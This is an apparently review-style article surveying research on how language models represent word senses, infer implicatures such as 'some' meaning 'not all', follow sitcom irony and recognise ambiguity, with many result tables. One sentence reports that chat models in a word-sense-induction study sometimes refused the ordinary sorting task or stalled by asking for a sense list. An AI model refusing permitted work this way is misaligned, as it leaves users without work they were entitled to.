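| Model | Layers | Distance between senses | Predictions matching after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | early | 0.07 | 34% |
| | middle | 0.22 | 77–79% |
| | late | 0.17 | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | early | 0.48 | 28–34% |
| | middle | 0.55 | 73–78% |
| | late | 0.48 | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | early | 0.38 | 23–24% |
| | middle | 0.63 | 66–69% |
| | late | 0.42 | 95% |

In all three models, the hidden states for a word's two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together, but the predictions for the two senses keep diverging. In GPT-2, the average divergence between predictions rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late ones. It was also highest in the late layers of the other two models. Words with related senses showed the same pattern. Scott and colleagues write that the predictions differ most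 where the hidden states are closest, but this slightly overstates their results, since the hidden states are no closer in the late layers than in the early ones.

Vectors can move closer together while the predictions they lead to move apart, because cosine distance treats all directions alike, while the step that produces predictions can give some directions much more weight. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02. But if the model scores a token such as "loan" by multiplying the second entry by ten, the token gets 10 in one context and −10 in the other.

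The swaps show that the distinction is still present in the late layers. Early swaps do very little, since the researchers only kept pairs whose predictions already overlapped by less than 40%. After an early swap, the later layers can still draw on "local" and restore the original sense. The figure of about 95% for late swaps is weaker evidence than the results from the middle layers, because with few layers left the model computes its next prediction almost entirely from the state that the researchers put in. A swap in the middle layers already carries over most of the prediction, even though many layers remain.

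The distances are harder to interpret because the words before the ambiguous one usually differ too. One pair in the first experiment was "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money." When the model processes "bank" in the first sentence, it has not yet reached "river", so the distance partly compares the first noun of one sentence with a later word in the other. The pairs the researchers kept for all three models even include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the model's hidden states at that word must be identical too.

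Scott and colleagues checked whether word order alone could explain the distances. They measured how far apart Llama's hidden states were for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms, so position can't be the whole explanation. But the reordered sentences share their vocabulary and topic, while the homonym sentences usually don't. A fairer comparison would have used a word with a single sense in two unrelated sentences.

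Models do not all rely on the same layer to distinguish a word's senses. When the researchers set a single layer's hidden states to zero, GPT-2 and Qwen lost nearly all the distance between senses if the layer was early, but little if it was late. Llama kept at least 85% of the distance whichever layer they chose, yet almost all the difference in its predictions disappeared. The researchers found no feature of the models' design that explained this.

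### What this means for search

Many search systems assume that texts with similar vectors have similar meanings. They store a vector for each document, compute another for the user's query, and return the documents whose vectors have the smallest cosine distance from the query's. Chatbots that look up documents before answering often work this way. If such a system takes its vectors from a model's late layers, it may rate a page on river banks and a page on savings banks as more alike than the model's predictions suggest.

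Scott and colleagues recommend using the model's middle layers or adding information from its predictions. But they didn't test a search system, and they call the connection "suggestive rather than direct". Search systems usually combine the vectors of all the words in a passage, so the vector for "water" may indicate the sense of "bank" even if the vector for "bank" doesn't. Developers also often train these models further so that distances between vectors reflect relevance.

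The middle layers aren't always best, either. Rivière and Trott compared the distances in each layer with people's ratings of how related two uses of a word were. For the 410-million-parameter model, the last layer matched the ratings best. The layer that puts senses furthest apart isn't necessarily the one that best matches people's ratings. This matters for a search system, because if it puts related uses too far apart, it might miss a page about a "savings bank" when someone searches for bank branches.

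### Separate senses or shades of meaning?

Vectors can represent differences of degree between uses of a word, whereas dictionaries number its senses as if each use belonged to exactly one. Several results suggest that models use these differences. Rivière and Trott drew on an earlier study in which people rated pairs of uses from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same sense). Distances between the vectors in the smallest Pythia model explained 15% of the variation in these ratings. This rose to 52% in the 410-million-parameter model and 60% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, close to the 64% that the researchers took as the human level.

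*MoVE* (2026) proposes a transformer that selects from a store of extra value vectors, and examines its selections for a few words. With enough context, the selections for "bank" differed about twice as much between the two senses as between two uses of the same sense (0.104 against 0.051). For "cold", physical and abstract uses differed only slightly more than two uses of the same kind. This fits the common view that the abstract sense extends the physical one, but a few words can't show that the pattern holds for the whole vocabulary.

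Other researchers look for something closer to a dictionary entry. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether this holds for word senses. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "The astronauts walked in outer space" and "The space between his teeth". The word had the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. They then checked whether the same feature was most active in both sentences.

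In deeper layers of GPT-2 Small, different senses were more likely to activate different features, and features from the attention output separated senses better than those from other parts of the same layer. Scott and colleagues found that distances in this model shrink towards the final layer. Together, the two results support the idea that the distinction between senses remains in a form that cosine distance partly misses. But the measure of separation only covers pairs with different meanings, so a method that gave every use of a word its own feature would get a perfect score. This could raise the scores of deeper layers, where hidden states generally depend on more context. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, used a different method to find interpretable directions in three models. These directions mostly responded to individual tokens in shallow layers and depended on more of the surrounding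 text in deeper layers.

Word sense induction is a stricter test of whether a word's uses fall into separate senses by themselves. A system must sort many uses of a word into groups without a list of senses or labelled examples. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that the usual tests include too many words with several senses, and so don't test whether a system can discover which words have more than one. They sampled nouns, verbs and adjectives from a corpus at their natural frequencies, so many had only one sense in the texts. No unsupervised method did better than putting all uses of each word into a single group. On a 100-point scale that rewards separating different senses and grouping uses of the same sense, the best specialised system scored 73 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.

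Some of the chat models' failures had little to do with meaning. The Llama models lost track of the task after about 300 examples, and all the chat models sometimes asked for a list of senses or refused to do the sorting. The models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. The result for the specialised systems is more informative, but they were also scored against WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Mosolova and colleagues themselves call the level of detail in such lists arbitrary. A system that merges two of WordNet's senses may have missed a real distinction or ignored one that hardly anybody makes.

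Models do much better when someone else has already defined the senses. Marques and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues in which leading models matched specialised systems at identifying the sense of a word in context, although Navigli notes in a later overview that they still struggle with rare senses. Overall, the evidence is consistent with the view that models represent meaning in degrees but can divide it into separate senses when a task requires it. This is probably an advantage for everyday reading, since people also find some senses closer than others, but it is less helpful for a contract, where a term either covers a case or doesn't.

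### Does the architecture amount to a theory of meaning?

Grindrod argues that the transformer embodies a theory of how context and meaning interact, which he calls the transformer theory. He assumes that models interpret sentences, and that a word's interpretation is the vector that the attention layers output. For readers who doubt this, he suggests treating a transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter, which can show how interpretation could work without proving that anyone interprets sentences that way.

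The theory combines parts of contextualism and minimalism. Like contextualism, it allows context to change the meaning of any word, not just words such as "I" that are marked as depending on context. Attention can change the vector for "green" even if nothing in its starting vector marks the word this way. Like minimalism, the theory gives each word a standing meaning, which is its starting vector. In a transformer, the starting vector and the later ones are lists of the same length, and Grindrod treats them as the same kind of thing, although the starting vector almost never passes through the layers unchanged. This differs from radical contextualism, which holds that a standing meaning is the wrong kind of thing to form part of what somebody says.

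This requires starting vectors to contain a fair amount of meaning. If they were only labels, transformers would better fit the more extreme view that words have no fixed meanings and people rely on their memories of past uses. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the starting vectors of RoBERTa's 50,265 tokens into 200 groups of nearby vectors. They found 67 groups with a clear theme, including body parts, clothing, time zones and family relations. One group consisted of politicians' names, which shows how hard it is to separate what a word means from facts about the world.

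A minimalist can accept all this and still reject the theory. A word's vector changes whenever the text before it changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Grindrod points out that the vectors for "Birds fly" are different when the sentence before it is "London is the capital of England." Likewise, Llama had different vectors for the same word in Scott and colleagues' reordered sentences, although a cat is the same kind of animal whether it is chasing or being chased. So even if every vector changes with context, some meanings may not. Cappelen and Lepore could say that "tall" keeps a single meaning while its vector also records the topic, the grammar and which words are likely to come next. The vectors' equal length doesn't settle much, since each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and only vectors of the same length can be added.

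To answer this, Grindrod would need a way to tell which changes in a vector are changes in meaning. The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)*, a response to another of his papers, argues more broadly that closeness between vectors inside a transformer may have nothing to do with similarity of meaning, and that a chatbot's success isn't enough to show that it does. The match with human ratings is better evidence, at least for ambiguous nouns, but it shows only that vectors contain information about meaning, which a minimalist needn't deny.

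Grindrod also concedes that the theory handles homonyms awkwardly. "Book" seems to have a core meaning, which context shifts towards the physical object or the text inside it. The two senses of "bank" share no such core, yet the model starts with the same vector for both, as it does for the senses of "rock". He suggests that the vector might itself encode that the word has several meanings. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues could predict from a word's vector alone whether the word was ambiguous, but they used an older kind of model that gives each word only one vector. Grindrod leaves open whether the same holds for a transformer's starting vectors.

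## How well do models infer what a speaker means beyond the words?

A reader can know what every word in a remark means and still miss its point. If someone asks "Are you a morning person?" and hears "I'm more of a night owl", the answer is no, although the reply doesn't contain the word. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), Ruis and colleagues tested whether models could tell if such replies meant yes or no. According to the results quoted in *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people averaged 86.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 reached 82.3% after seeing one solved example, and 86.5% when it saw five and reasoned in writing before answering.

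Ruis and colleagues' other main conclusion, stated in their subtitle, is that "fine-tuning strategy matters". Fine-tuning is further training after a model has learned to predict text. Kou and colleagues later scored saved versions of open models on the same kind of exchange, without letting them reason first. OLMo-3's score rose from 67% to 77% when its developers trained it on examples with written-out reasoning. OLMo-2's score rose from 70% to 73% after training on instructions, but lost most of that gain in later stages.

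Explanations seem to help small models in particular. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on indirect replies, such as answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" Training on explanations as well as the right answers made the models 11 percentage points more accurate on average than training on the answers alone, though one model did slightly worse with explanations under one of the two training methods.

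In *A Fine-Grained Comparison of Pragmatic Language Understanding in Humans and Language Models* (2023), Hu and colleagues tested more kinds of inferred meaning, using short stories with multiple-choice questions. In one story, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone else and his friend laughs, "You are so slow!" The options include the ironic reading (John is an outstanding runner), the literal one (he is not a good runner) and irrelevant ones (he needs a new computer), so a wrong answer shows what kind of mistake the model made. The models trailed people most on humour, irony and replies that openly break one of Grice's maxims, as when a woman whose date asks where she lives says "I live on the moon."

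### From short stories to longer dialogue

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, combined both kinds of test and added a harder one. Their 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, cover eight phenomena: coherence, deceit, humour, indirect speech, irony, metaphor, broken maxims, and yes-or-no replies like the one about the night owl. For humour, irony and broken maxims, they also took longer dialogues from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. In one dialogue, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger covering his body with oil, and the model has to work out that he doesn't want a massage.

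The researchers tested eight models, four of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Ten native speakers of each language answered the sitcom items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Short stories, average of eight models | Sitcom dialogue, average of eight models | Sitcom dialogue, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sitcom dialogue, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 61 | 42 | 78 | 66 |
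| English irony | 66 | 54 | 95 | 85 |
| English broken maxims | 68 | 53 | 87 | 79 |
| Chinese humour | 59 | 42 | 85 | 67 |
| Chinese irony | 66 | 52 | 95 | 90 |
| Chinese broken maxims | 58 | 49 | 90 | 91 |

Averaged over the three phenomena, every model did worse on the dialogues than on the short stories. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because readers of a longer exchange must combine hints from several turns. That is plausible, but people answered only the dialogues, so we don't know how much better they would have done on the stories. The humour items are also a strange test of understanding, because the "correct" answer is whichever punchline the scriptwriters used, and people chose it only two-thirds of the time.

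Models generally trailed people, but the best one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, beat the human average in five of the six rows and came within a point in the other. Across all the tasks, it averaged 93.5% in English and 92.9% in Chinese. Some of this could be memory, because transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are online, and Cao and colleagues kept the wording of the dialogue when they changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes. But the scores may also understate what the models can do in normal use, because the researchers switched off or minimized the models' own reasoning so that it wouldn't interfere with the prompts they were comparing.

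When models answered incorrectly, they tended to choose the literal option. On the short stories, 79% of their errors in English and 66% in Chinese were literal. On the dialogues, literal answers made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's for all three phenomena in both languages. The difference was small for English irony (54% against 45%) and very large for Chinese irony (76% against 15%), although the 15% is based on only about 20 mistakes by the ten Chinese speakers.

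Cao and colleagues explain that the literal option tends to be close in wording to the remark. "He is enthusiastic about getting a massage" nearly paraphrases what the man with the stiff neck said, while the right answer reverses it. A model that is unsure may choose the option that best matches the words. BERT had a similar weakness when it judged entailments by the words that two sentences shared. People who miss the irony don't seem to choose the option closest to the wording as often. Half of the Chinese speakers' mistakes on irony were options that were only related to the scene.

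The prompt also affected the kinds of errors models made. When Cao and colleagues told the models to consider what the speaker was thinking, a smaller share of their errors were literal interpretations, but that share rose slightly when they told the models only to think step by step. This raises the question of what happens when a model reasons at length without being told to, as many now do.

### What thinking does to "some" and "or"

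Before answering, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, a text in which it works through the problem. Developers call this "thinking", and users can often limit it or turn it off. Kou and colleagues used these settings to compare each model with itself, keeping its parameters fixed and varying only how much it wrote before answering.

In a typical item, a speaker says, "Some teenagers criticize Guy." The model then has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes that not all teenagers criticize Guy. "Yes" means that it draws the scalar implicature, and "no" means that it reads "some" literally. If R is the percentage of answers that draw the implicature, the effect of thinking is

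R(full thinking) − R(no thinking)

Theories of how people understand "some" make opposite predictions about whether more thinking produces more implicatures. According to one, inferring "not all" takes effort, so more thinking should produce more implicatures. People who reject "Some elephants are mammals" do take longer than people who accept it, which fits Heyman and Schaeken's results. According to the other, listeners infer "not all" automatically and drop it if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it, so more thinking could produce fewer implicatures.

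The results fit the second prediction better than the first. Of the 40 open models, 30 drew significantly fewer implicatures from "some", "or" or both when they reasoned at full length. The implicature of "or" is "not both". Four models drew more implicatures, one changed in only one answer format, and five showed no significant change. Results for the seven closed models were more mixed. The table covers a selection of models. Its first two columns show the change in the percentage of implicatures drawn, and the last shows the change in accuracy on indirect replies like the one about the night owl. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

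| Model | "some" | "or" | Indirect replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2* | −36.4* | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3* | −46.5* | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0* | −57.6* | +26.0* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7 | −22.2* | +10.5* |
| GPT-5 | −20.6* | −18.8* | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | −20.0* | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9* | +1.9 | +10.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2* | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Thinking mostly helped with inferences that depend on the particular context. Qwen3-8B improved by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on a second set of indirect replies. In one example from that set, someone considering a new job is asked whether they want a new challenge and says they have been bored at work. None of the 14 models tested on that set got significantly worse with thinking.

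The difference probably arises because "some" is easy to check logically. A model that examines "Some teenagers criticize Guy" can determine that it doesn't entail "not all". But "I've been bored at work", read literally, doesn't answer the question, so the model has to infer why someone would say it, and extra reasoning helps with that.

The same account explains why the opening words of a model's reasoning affected its answers. Kou and colleagues made some models begin their reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker meant to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then inferred "not all" from "some" 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it chose its own opening and 39.7% when it answered without reasoning. A sentence of the same length about careful reasoning raised the figure only to 11.5%. The benefit was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the sentence about intentions raised the figure from zero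 to 12.8% and one about strict logic raised it to 9.0%.

### How much depends on the question

On the available evidence, DeepSeek-V4 is an exception, but Kou and colleagues tested it only with yes-or-no questions, and the question format can change the result. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew more implicatures when it had to answer yes or no, but fewer when it had to choose among three options. Much of the increase came from a greater tendency to say yes. Thinking also made it say yes more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, and made it draw fewer implicatures when they reworded the question so that "no" expressed the implicature.

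Qwen3-8B, which supplies many of the paper's detailed results, has the opposite problem. When "no" was the answer that expressed the implicature, thinking raised the rate at which it drew implicatures by 22.7 points. Its apparent literalness could therefore be partly a drift towards "no". Kou and colleagues point out that it also became more literal in the three-option format, where its score for "some" fell by 34 points. But in that format they asked whether the second sentence "must be true if the first is true", which is close to asking about entailment, so the literal answer is the right one.

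Other models besides Qwen3-8B support the main finding. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b became more literal about "some" however the researchers worded the question. GPT-5 became more literal even though it also became more likely to say yes in general, which should have pushed its score the other way. The finding is less certain for the newest closed models. GPT-5.4 changed only on "or", and the researchers didn't test how GPT-6 reads "some", though they used it to label some of the answers.

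### Early and late in the trace

Qwen3-8B drew implicatures more often after a little thinking but less often after a lot. When Kou and colleagues stopped its thinking after 128 tokens, it drew the implicature of "some" 37.2 points more often than with no thinking. The increase was only 5.1 points after 512 tokens, and after 1,024 tokens the model drew the implicature 21.8 points less often than with no thinking. For "or", the early rise was only 4 points, and the rate had already fallen below the no-thinking level by 512 tokens.

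To find where the reading changed, the researchers also cut complete traces off at successive points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. With nothing written, Qwen3-8B took "some" to imply "not all" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In 67.4% of the traces, the model gave the "not all" answer at one or more early cuts but ended with the literal one. In 31.4%, it gave the literal answer at every cut.

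The paper's title, *Entertain, then Cancel*, comes from this pattern. Most of the models the researchers examined this way ended far more literal than they began, but fewer showed the early rise. Qwen3-32B's score fell from the start, and Skywork-OR1's dropped within 32 tokens and then stayed level.

A forced answer is only indirect evidence of what the model had concluded by that point. Traces are rarely cut off mid-sentence in normal use, and some models often gave no valid answer after a cut. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The trace breaks off just after suggesting that the answer may be no, but the model answers yes. The method does show what a model does when it has to stop early, which matters to a developer who sets a short reasoning limit.

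Kou and colleagues tried using the early answers as a remedy. For questions about "some" and "or", they kept the model's answer after 128 tokens and discarded the later one. On new items, this raised Qwen3-8B's rate of expected "not all" and "not both" answers from 1.2% to 20.5%. About four out of five answers still missed the expected meaning, so the remedy is only partial.

### When the literal reading appears in training

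Some models interpret "some" more literally than others, even when they don't reason before answering. To find which stage of training caused this difference, Kou and colleagues compared the probabilities that saved versions of the same models gave to the two answers.

The rate at which OLMo-3 drew the implicature fell from 75.6% to 39.7% when developers trained it on examples of reasoning, and was 32.1% in the final version. Tülu-3's rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with preference tuning, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. Later training with automatic checks of its answers did not change the rate.

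Training in mathematics does not necessarily make models read "some" as a logician would. When OLMo-3's developers trained the original model on mathematics with automatic checks, without the examples of reasoning, its score stayed at 78.2%. Examples of reasoning do not always lead to the literal reading either. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drew the implicature 85.9% of the time, about twice as often as the model it was built from. The literal reading therefore comes from particular training recipes, and developers could probably change it. However, these comparisons are between finished models that differ in more than one respect.

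Thinking has less effect on how a model interprets "some" when the model already reads the word literally. At OLMo-3's preference-tuning stage, thinking lowered the model's score for "some" by 32.1 points, but in the final version it lowered the score by only 2.6 points.

### Is a literal "some" an error?

Kou and colleagues treat both the literal and the inferred reading as legitimate, so they don't count a literal answer as a mistake. When the question is whether a sentence is true, the literal answer is strictly correct.

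Gricean reasoning can even support answering "no" in the experiment. Masha could infer "not all" only by assuming that Dan had seen the exam results, and "Some teenagers criticize Guy" does not indicate whether the speaker has asked all the teenagers. A model that reasons for longer might account for this gap, and its answer would then look literal even though it came from careful reasoning about the speaker.

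The researchers' other scenarios, in which the speaker had examined either all of the objects or only some, can test this. Among the scenarios they checked, a panel of trained annotators judged "some" misleading in all 12 where the speaker had examined every object and every object fitted the description, and fine in all 12 where the speaker had examined only some of the objects. A model that thought carefully about the speaker should make the same distinction, and more sharply the longer it thinks.

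Most models hardly adjusted their reading of "some" to what the speaker knew. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's answers differed by only 4.2 points between scenarios that varied the speaker's knowledge. Only gpt-oss-120b made good use of that knowledge, though its difference fell from 84.0 points at low effort to 62.5 at high effort. The charitable explanation therefore fails for the other models, because even though a literal reading of "some" isn't itself a fault, they sometimes read it literally without regard to what the speaker knew.

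If a programmer who has just seen the full results writes that some of the tests failed, a colleague will assume that others passed. An assistant that leaves open whether they all failed makes no logical error, but it misses information that the programmer conveyed.

### Differences of degree

The strength of a scalar implicature also varies from word to word. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but they infer "not hot" from "warm" much less often. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. It can be used to test whether a model follows human usage or has just learned to put "not" in front of the stronger word.

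Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six small models on 60 pairs of words, with 100 sentences for each pair. When the models had to choose between two conclusions, such as "The soup is not hot" and "The soup is hot" from "The soup is warm", the Qwen2 models often scored close to 100% because they chose the "not" sentence for almost every pair, including those where people rarely would. When Cho asked them about one sentence at a time, their scores were lower but differed between pairs, which is closer to how people use the words.

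Cho also compared the models' explicit answers with the probabilities they gave to each sentence as a continuation. The two measures correlated only weakly, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25. Cho relates this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what someone knows about a language, and performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. The results give little support to researchers who treat a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. Neither measure was consistently better, and each showed the expected gradation in some models but not in others. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test models than for judging what current ones can do.

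Larger models capture many differences of degree. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a party game in which one player gives a clue and another guesses a number on a scale between two opposites. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person had to convey 70 and chose "early winter". Other people's guesses averaged 76.3. The researchers gave 100 such problems to a range of models and collected 40 human guesses for each. The best models, such as GPT-4.1, were nearly as accurate as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family generally correlated above 0.9 with the average human guess.

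However, their guesses varied less than people's. One person may reasonably think "early winter" means 65 and another 85. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one number captures the typical reading but not how much readers differ. The spread can matter as much as the average to a writer who wants to know how an audience might take a phrase.

### Taking an implicature back

A speaker can cancel an implicature, so a good listener must be able to give it up. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancels or weakens it. For example, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers play golf near home, until one of them adds that the house is taking up their time.

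The researchers counted a model as recognizing an implicature if it gave the implied statement a higher probability than its negation, and as responding to the cancellation if that probability fell after the follow-up. A successful update required both. The table shows the proportion of successes for people and for whichever model did best.

| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing "not all" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
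| Recognizing implied links in news articles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Recognizing implicatures in invented exchanges | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Recognizing implicatures in real phone calls | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Updating in invented exchanges | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Updating in real phone calls | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The perfect score for "not all" is very weak evidence that models infer what a speaker means. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored 100% when the researchers removed the conversation and asked only whether the implied statement, such as "Not all places nail them for tax", was true. Statements of this form are usually true, so a model can accept them without understanding the remark that implied them.

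The gap on real phone calls is harder to explain away, but it may be smaller than it looks. People rated how likely each implied statement was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an implicature as recognized if its rating was above those people's own average. Half the items each person rated included a cancellation, which lowered that average, so this was probably an easier standard than the one for models. The method also puts GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. The researchers estimated its probabilities from ten answers per item, so if it answered "true" all ten times, no further evidence could raise the estimate. This may partly explain why it succeeded on only 32% of the phone calls when the follow-up strengthened the implicature.

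Thinking looks better in this test than it did with "some" alone. Kou and colleagues ran the same items on Qwen3-8B. Without thinking, it accepted every "not all" implicature but became less confident after only 46.4% of the cancellations. With full thinking, it accepted 65.2% of the implicatures and became less confident after 94.2% of the cancellations. A test of recognition alone would record this as a decline, but understanding the conversation also requires a listener to stop believing "not all" after the speaker says "I think they all do that now."

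A single implicature score is therefore poor evidence of competence, because a model can get one by answering the same way regardless of context. A better test is to change the context and see whether the answer changes when it should. By that standard, thinking made Qwen3-8B better at adjusting its answer when an implicature was cancelled, but didn't fix a weakness in the scenarios about speakers' knowledge.

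### Partners who know different things

In all these tests, the model answers questions about what somebody else said. In a joint task, it also has to say the right things itself. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, gave models a simulated Lego puzzle in which three "Directors" each see one side of a structure and a "Builder" has to construct it from their instructions. They succeed only if each Director tells the Builder what the others can't.

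The researchers first measured how models performed without this obstacle. When GPT-4.1-mini worked alone with all three views and a tool that suggested legal moves, it completed a further 62% of the structure in 20 turns. When copies of it played all four roles and everyone could see everything, they added only 10%. With private views, they added 6%. Most of the loss therefore came before any information was private, when the models first had to communicate and the Builder lost the suggested moves. The drop from 10% to 6% is within the margin of error.

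Telling the Builder to consider whether each instruction was accurate, relevant, clear and suitably informative raised progress from 6% to 9%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The same prompt made no clear difference when the stronger GPT-5.4-mini played the Directors. VanderHoeven and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger model's instructions were already clear enough for a Builder that read them literally. None of these models is large, and the researchers had no human scores from the same simulation.

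They then sorted the Directors' bad instructions by which of Grice's maxims each one broke. They call these breaches "flouting", but for Grice, a speaker who flouts a maxim breaks it openly in order to convey something, as the woman who lives on the moon does. A Director who gets the colour of a block wrong isn't hinting at anything. The results show which accidental failures of communication a listener can repair.

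Inaccurate descriptions hurt performance most, followed by irrelevant instructions, such as demands for changes to a wall that was already complete. Overlong messages hurt the weaker Builder more than the stronger one. Giving two instructions at once made almost no difference to either, because the Builder could choose between them. The stronger Builder could make sense of unclear messages but couldn't recover facts that a message got wrong. It turned more of the inaccurate instructions into legal moves, but those moves were no more likely to be correct.

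## Do models notice when a request has more than one meaning?

A model needs three separate abilities to respond well to a request with more than one reading. It must be able to answer each reading when someone asks for it explicitly, notice that more than one is possible, and tell the user. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model answers only "Scarlett Johansson", the user can't tell whether it doesn't know who voiced the earlier snake, knows but didn't think of that film, or thought of it and left it out.

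Strictly speaking, this question is underspecified rather than ambiguous, because it leaves open which film the user means. But most researchers who test models call both kinds of request ambiguous, and handling either kind requires the same three abilities.

### Recognizing ambiguity when asked

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test, AmbiEnt, with 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. The test identifies ambiguity by its effect on entailment. For example, Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" entails that the elephant was in the pajamas on one reading but not on the other. When GPT-4 had to write out the possible meanings, crowdworkers judged 32% of its versions correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

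In several later tests, models answer only yes or no, and the results are hard to interpret because models tend to favour one answer. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, turned 40 English sentences into 1,529 by changing a word or the word order. They count "The man saw the woman with the telescope" as ambiguous, since either person may have the telescope, but "The man saw the woman with the book" as clear, since nobody uses a book to see. Four models of about 7 billion parameters averaged between 25% and 78% correct, depending on the model and the kind of ambiguity. Gemma did best on sentences like the telescope one, with 53%, but it said yes to almost everything.

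In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases. When twelve models had to answer in one word, they scored between 43% and 63%, while calling every item unambiguous would have scored 58%. Reasoning in writing first made the models favor one answer less, but it lowered overall accuracy for most of them.

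Qwen3-32B's reasoning shows some of the ways a model can misjudge ambiguity. One Chinese phrase can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". The model identified both readings but rejected the second as less natural and labeled the phrase unambiguous. For another phrase, it identified only one reading. It also labeled a sentence about scientific evidence ambiguous because people may disagree about what counts as scientific evidence, which is closer to vagueness.

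Mo and colleagues also had models translate each sentence into English 50 times. One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before instruction tuning, Qwen3-8B gave the first translation 36% of the time and the second 46%. After tuning, it always gave the first, while the larger tuned Qwen3-14B always gave the second. A consistent translation is therefore poor evidence that a sentence has only one meaning.

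The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. They used entropy to measure how much the translations varied in meaning. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of translations with a given meaning, and it is zero if all 50 translations mean the same. For Qwen3-8B, tuning lowered the average entropy from 1.32 to 0.41 for ambiguous sentences and from 1.07 to 0.31 for clear ones. Since entropy also fell sharply for clear sentences, most of the variety that tuning removed was unrelated to ambiguity. Average entropy was 23% higher for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones before tuning, and 33% higher afterwards.

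A model's hidden states may contain information about ambiguity that its answers don't reflect. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a hidden state whether a sentence was ambiguous. Probes that used the hidden state of the last noun were right at least 90% of the time. But all 142 sentences in this experiment were variants of the telescope sentence, and in the researchers' examples the last noun determines whether the sentence is ambiguous. A probe could therefore do well just by distinguishing optical instruments from books and dresses.

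Newer models are good at identifying types of ambiguity when told that a task is ambiguous. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), models received a list of ambiguity types and had to name exactly three for each task. Of the types that Claude Sonnet 4.5 named, 92% were correct, compared with 88% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for DeepSeek 3.2. This is good evidence that the models can classify ambiguities, but it doesn't show whether they would notice them without being told.

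### Answering anyway

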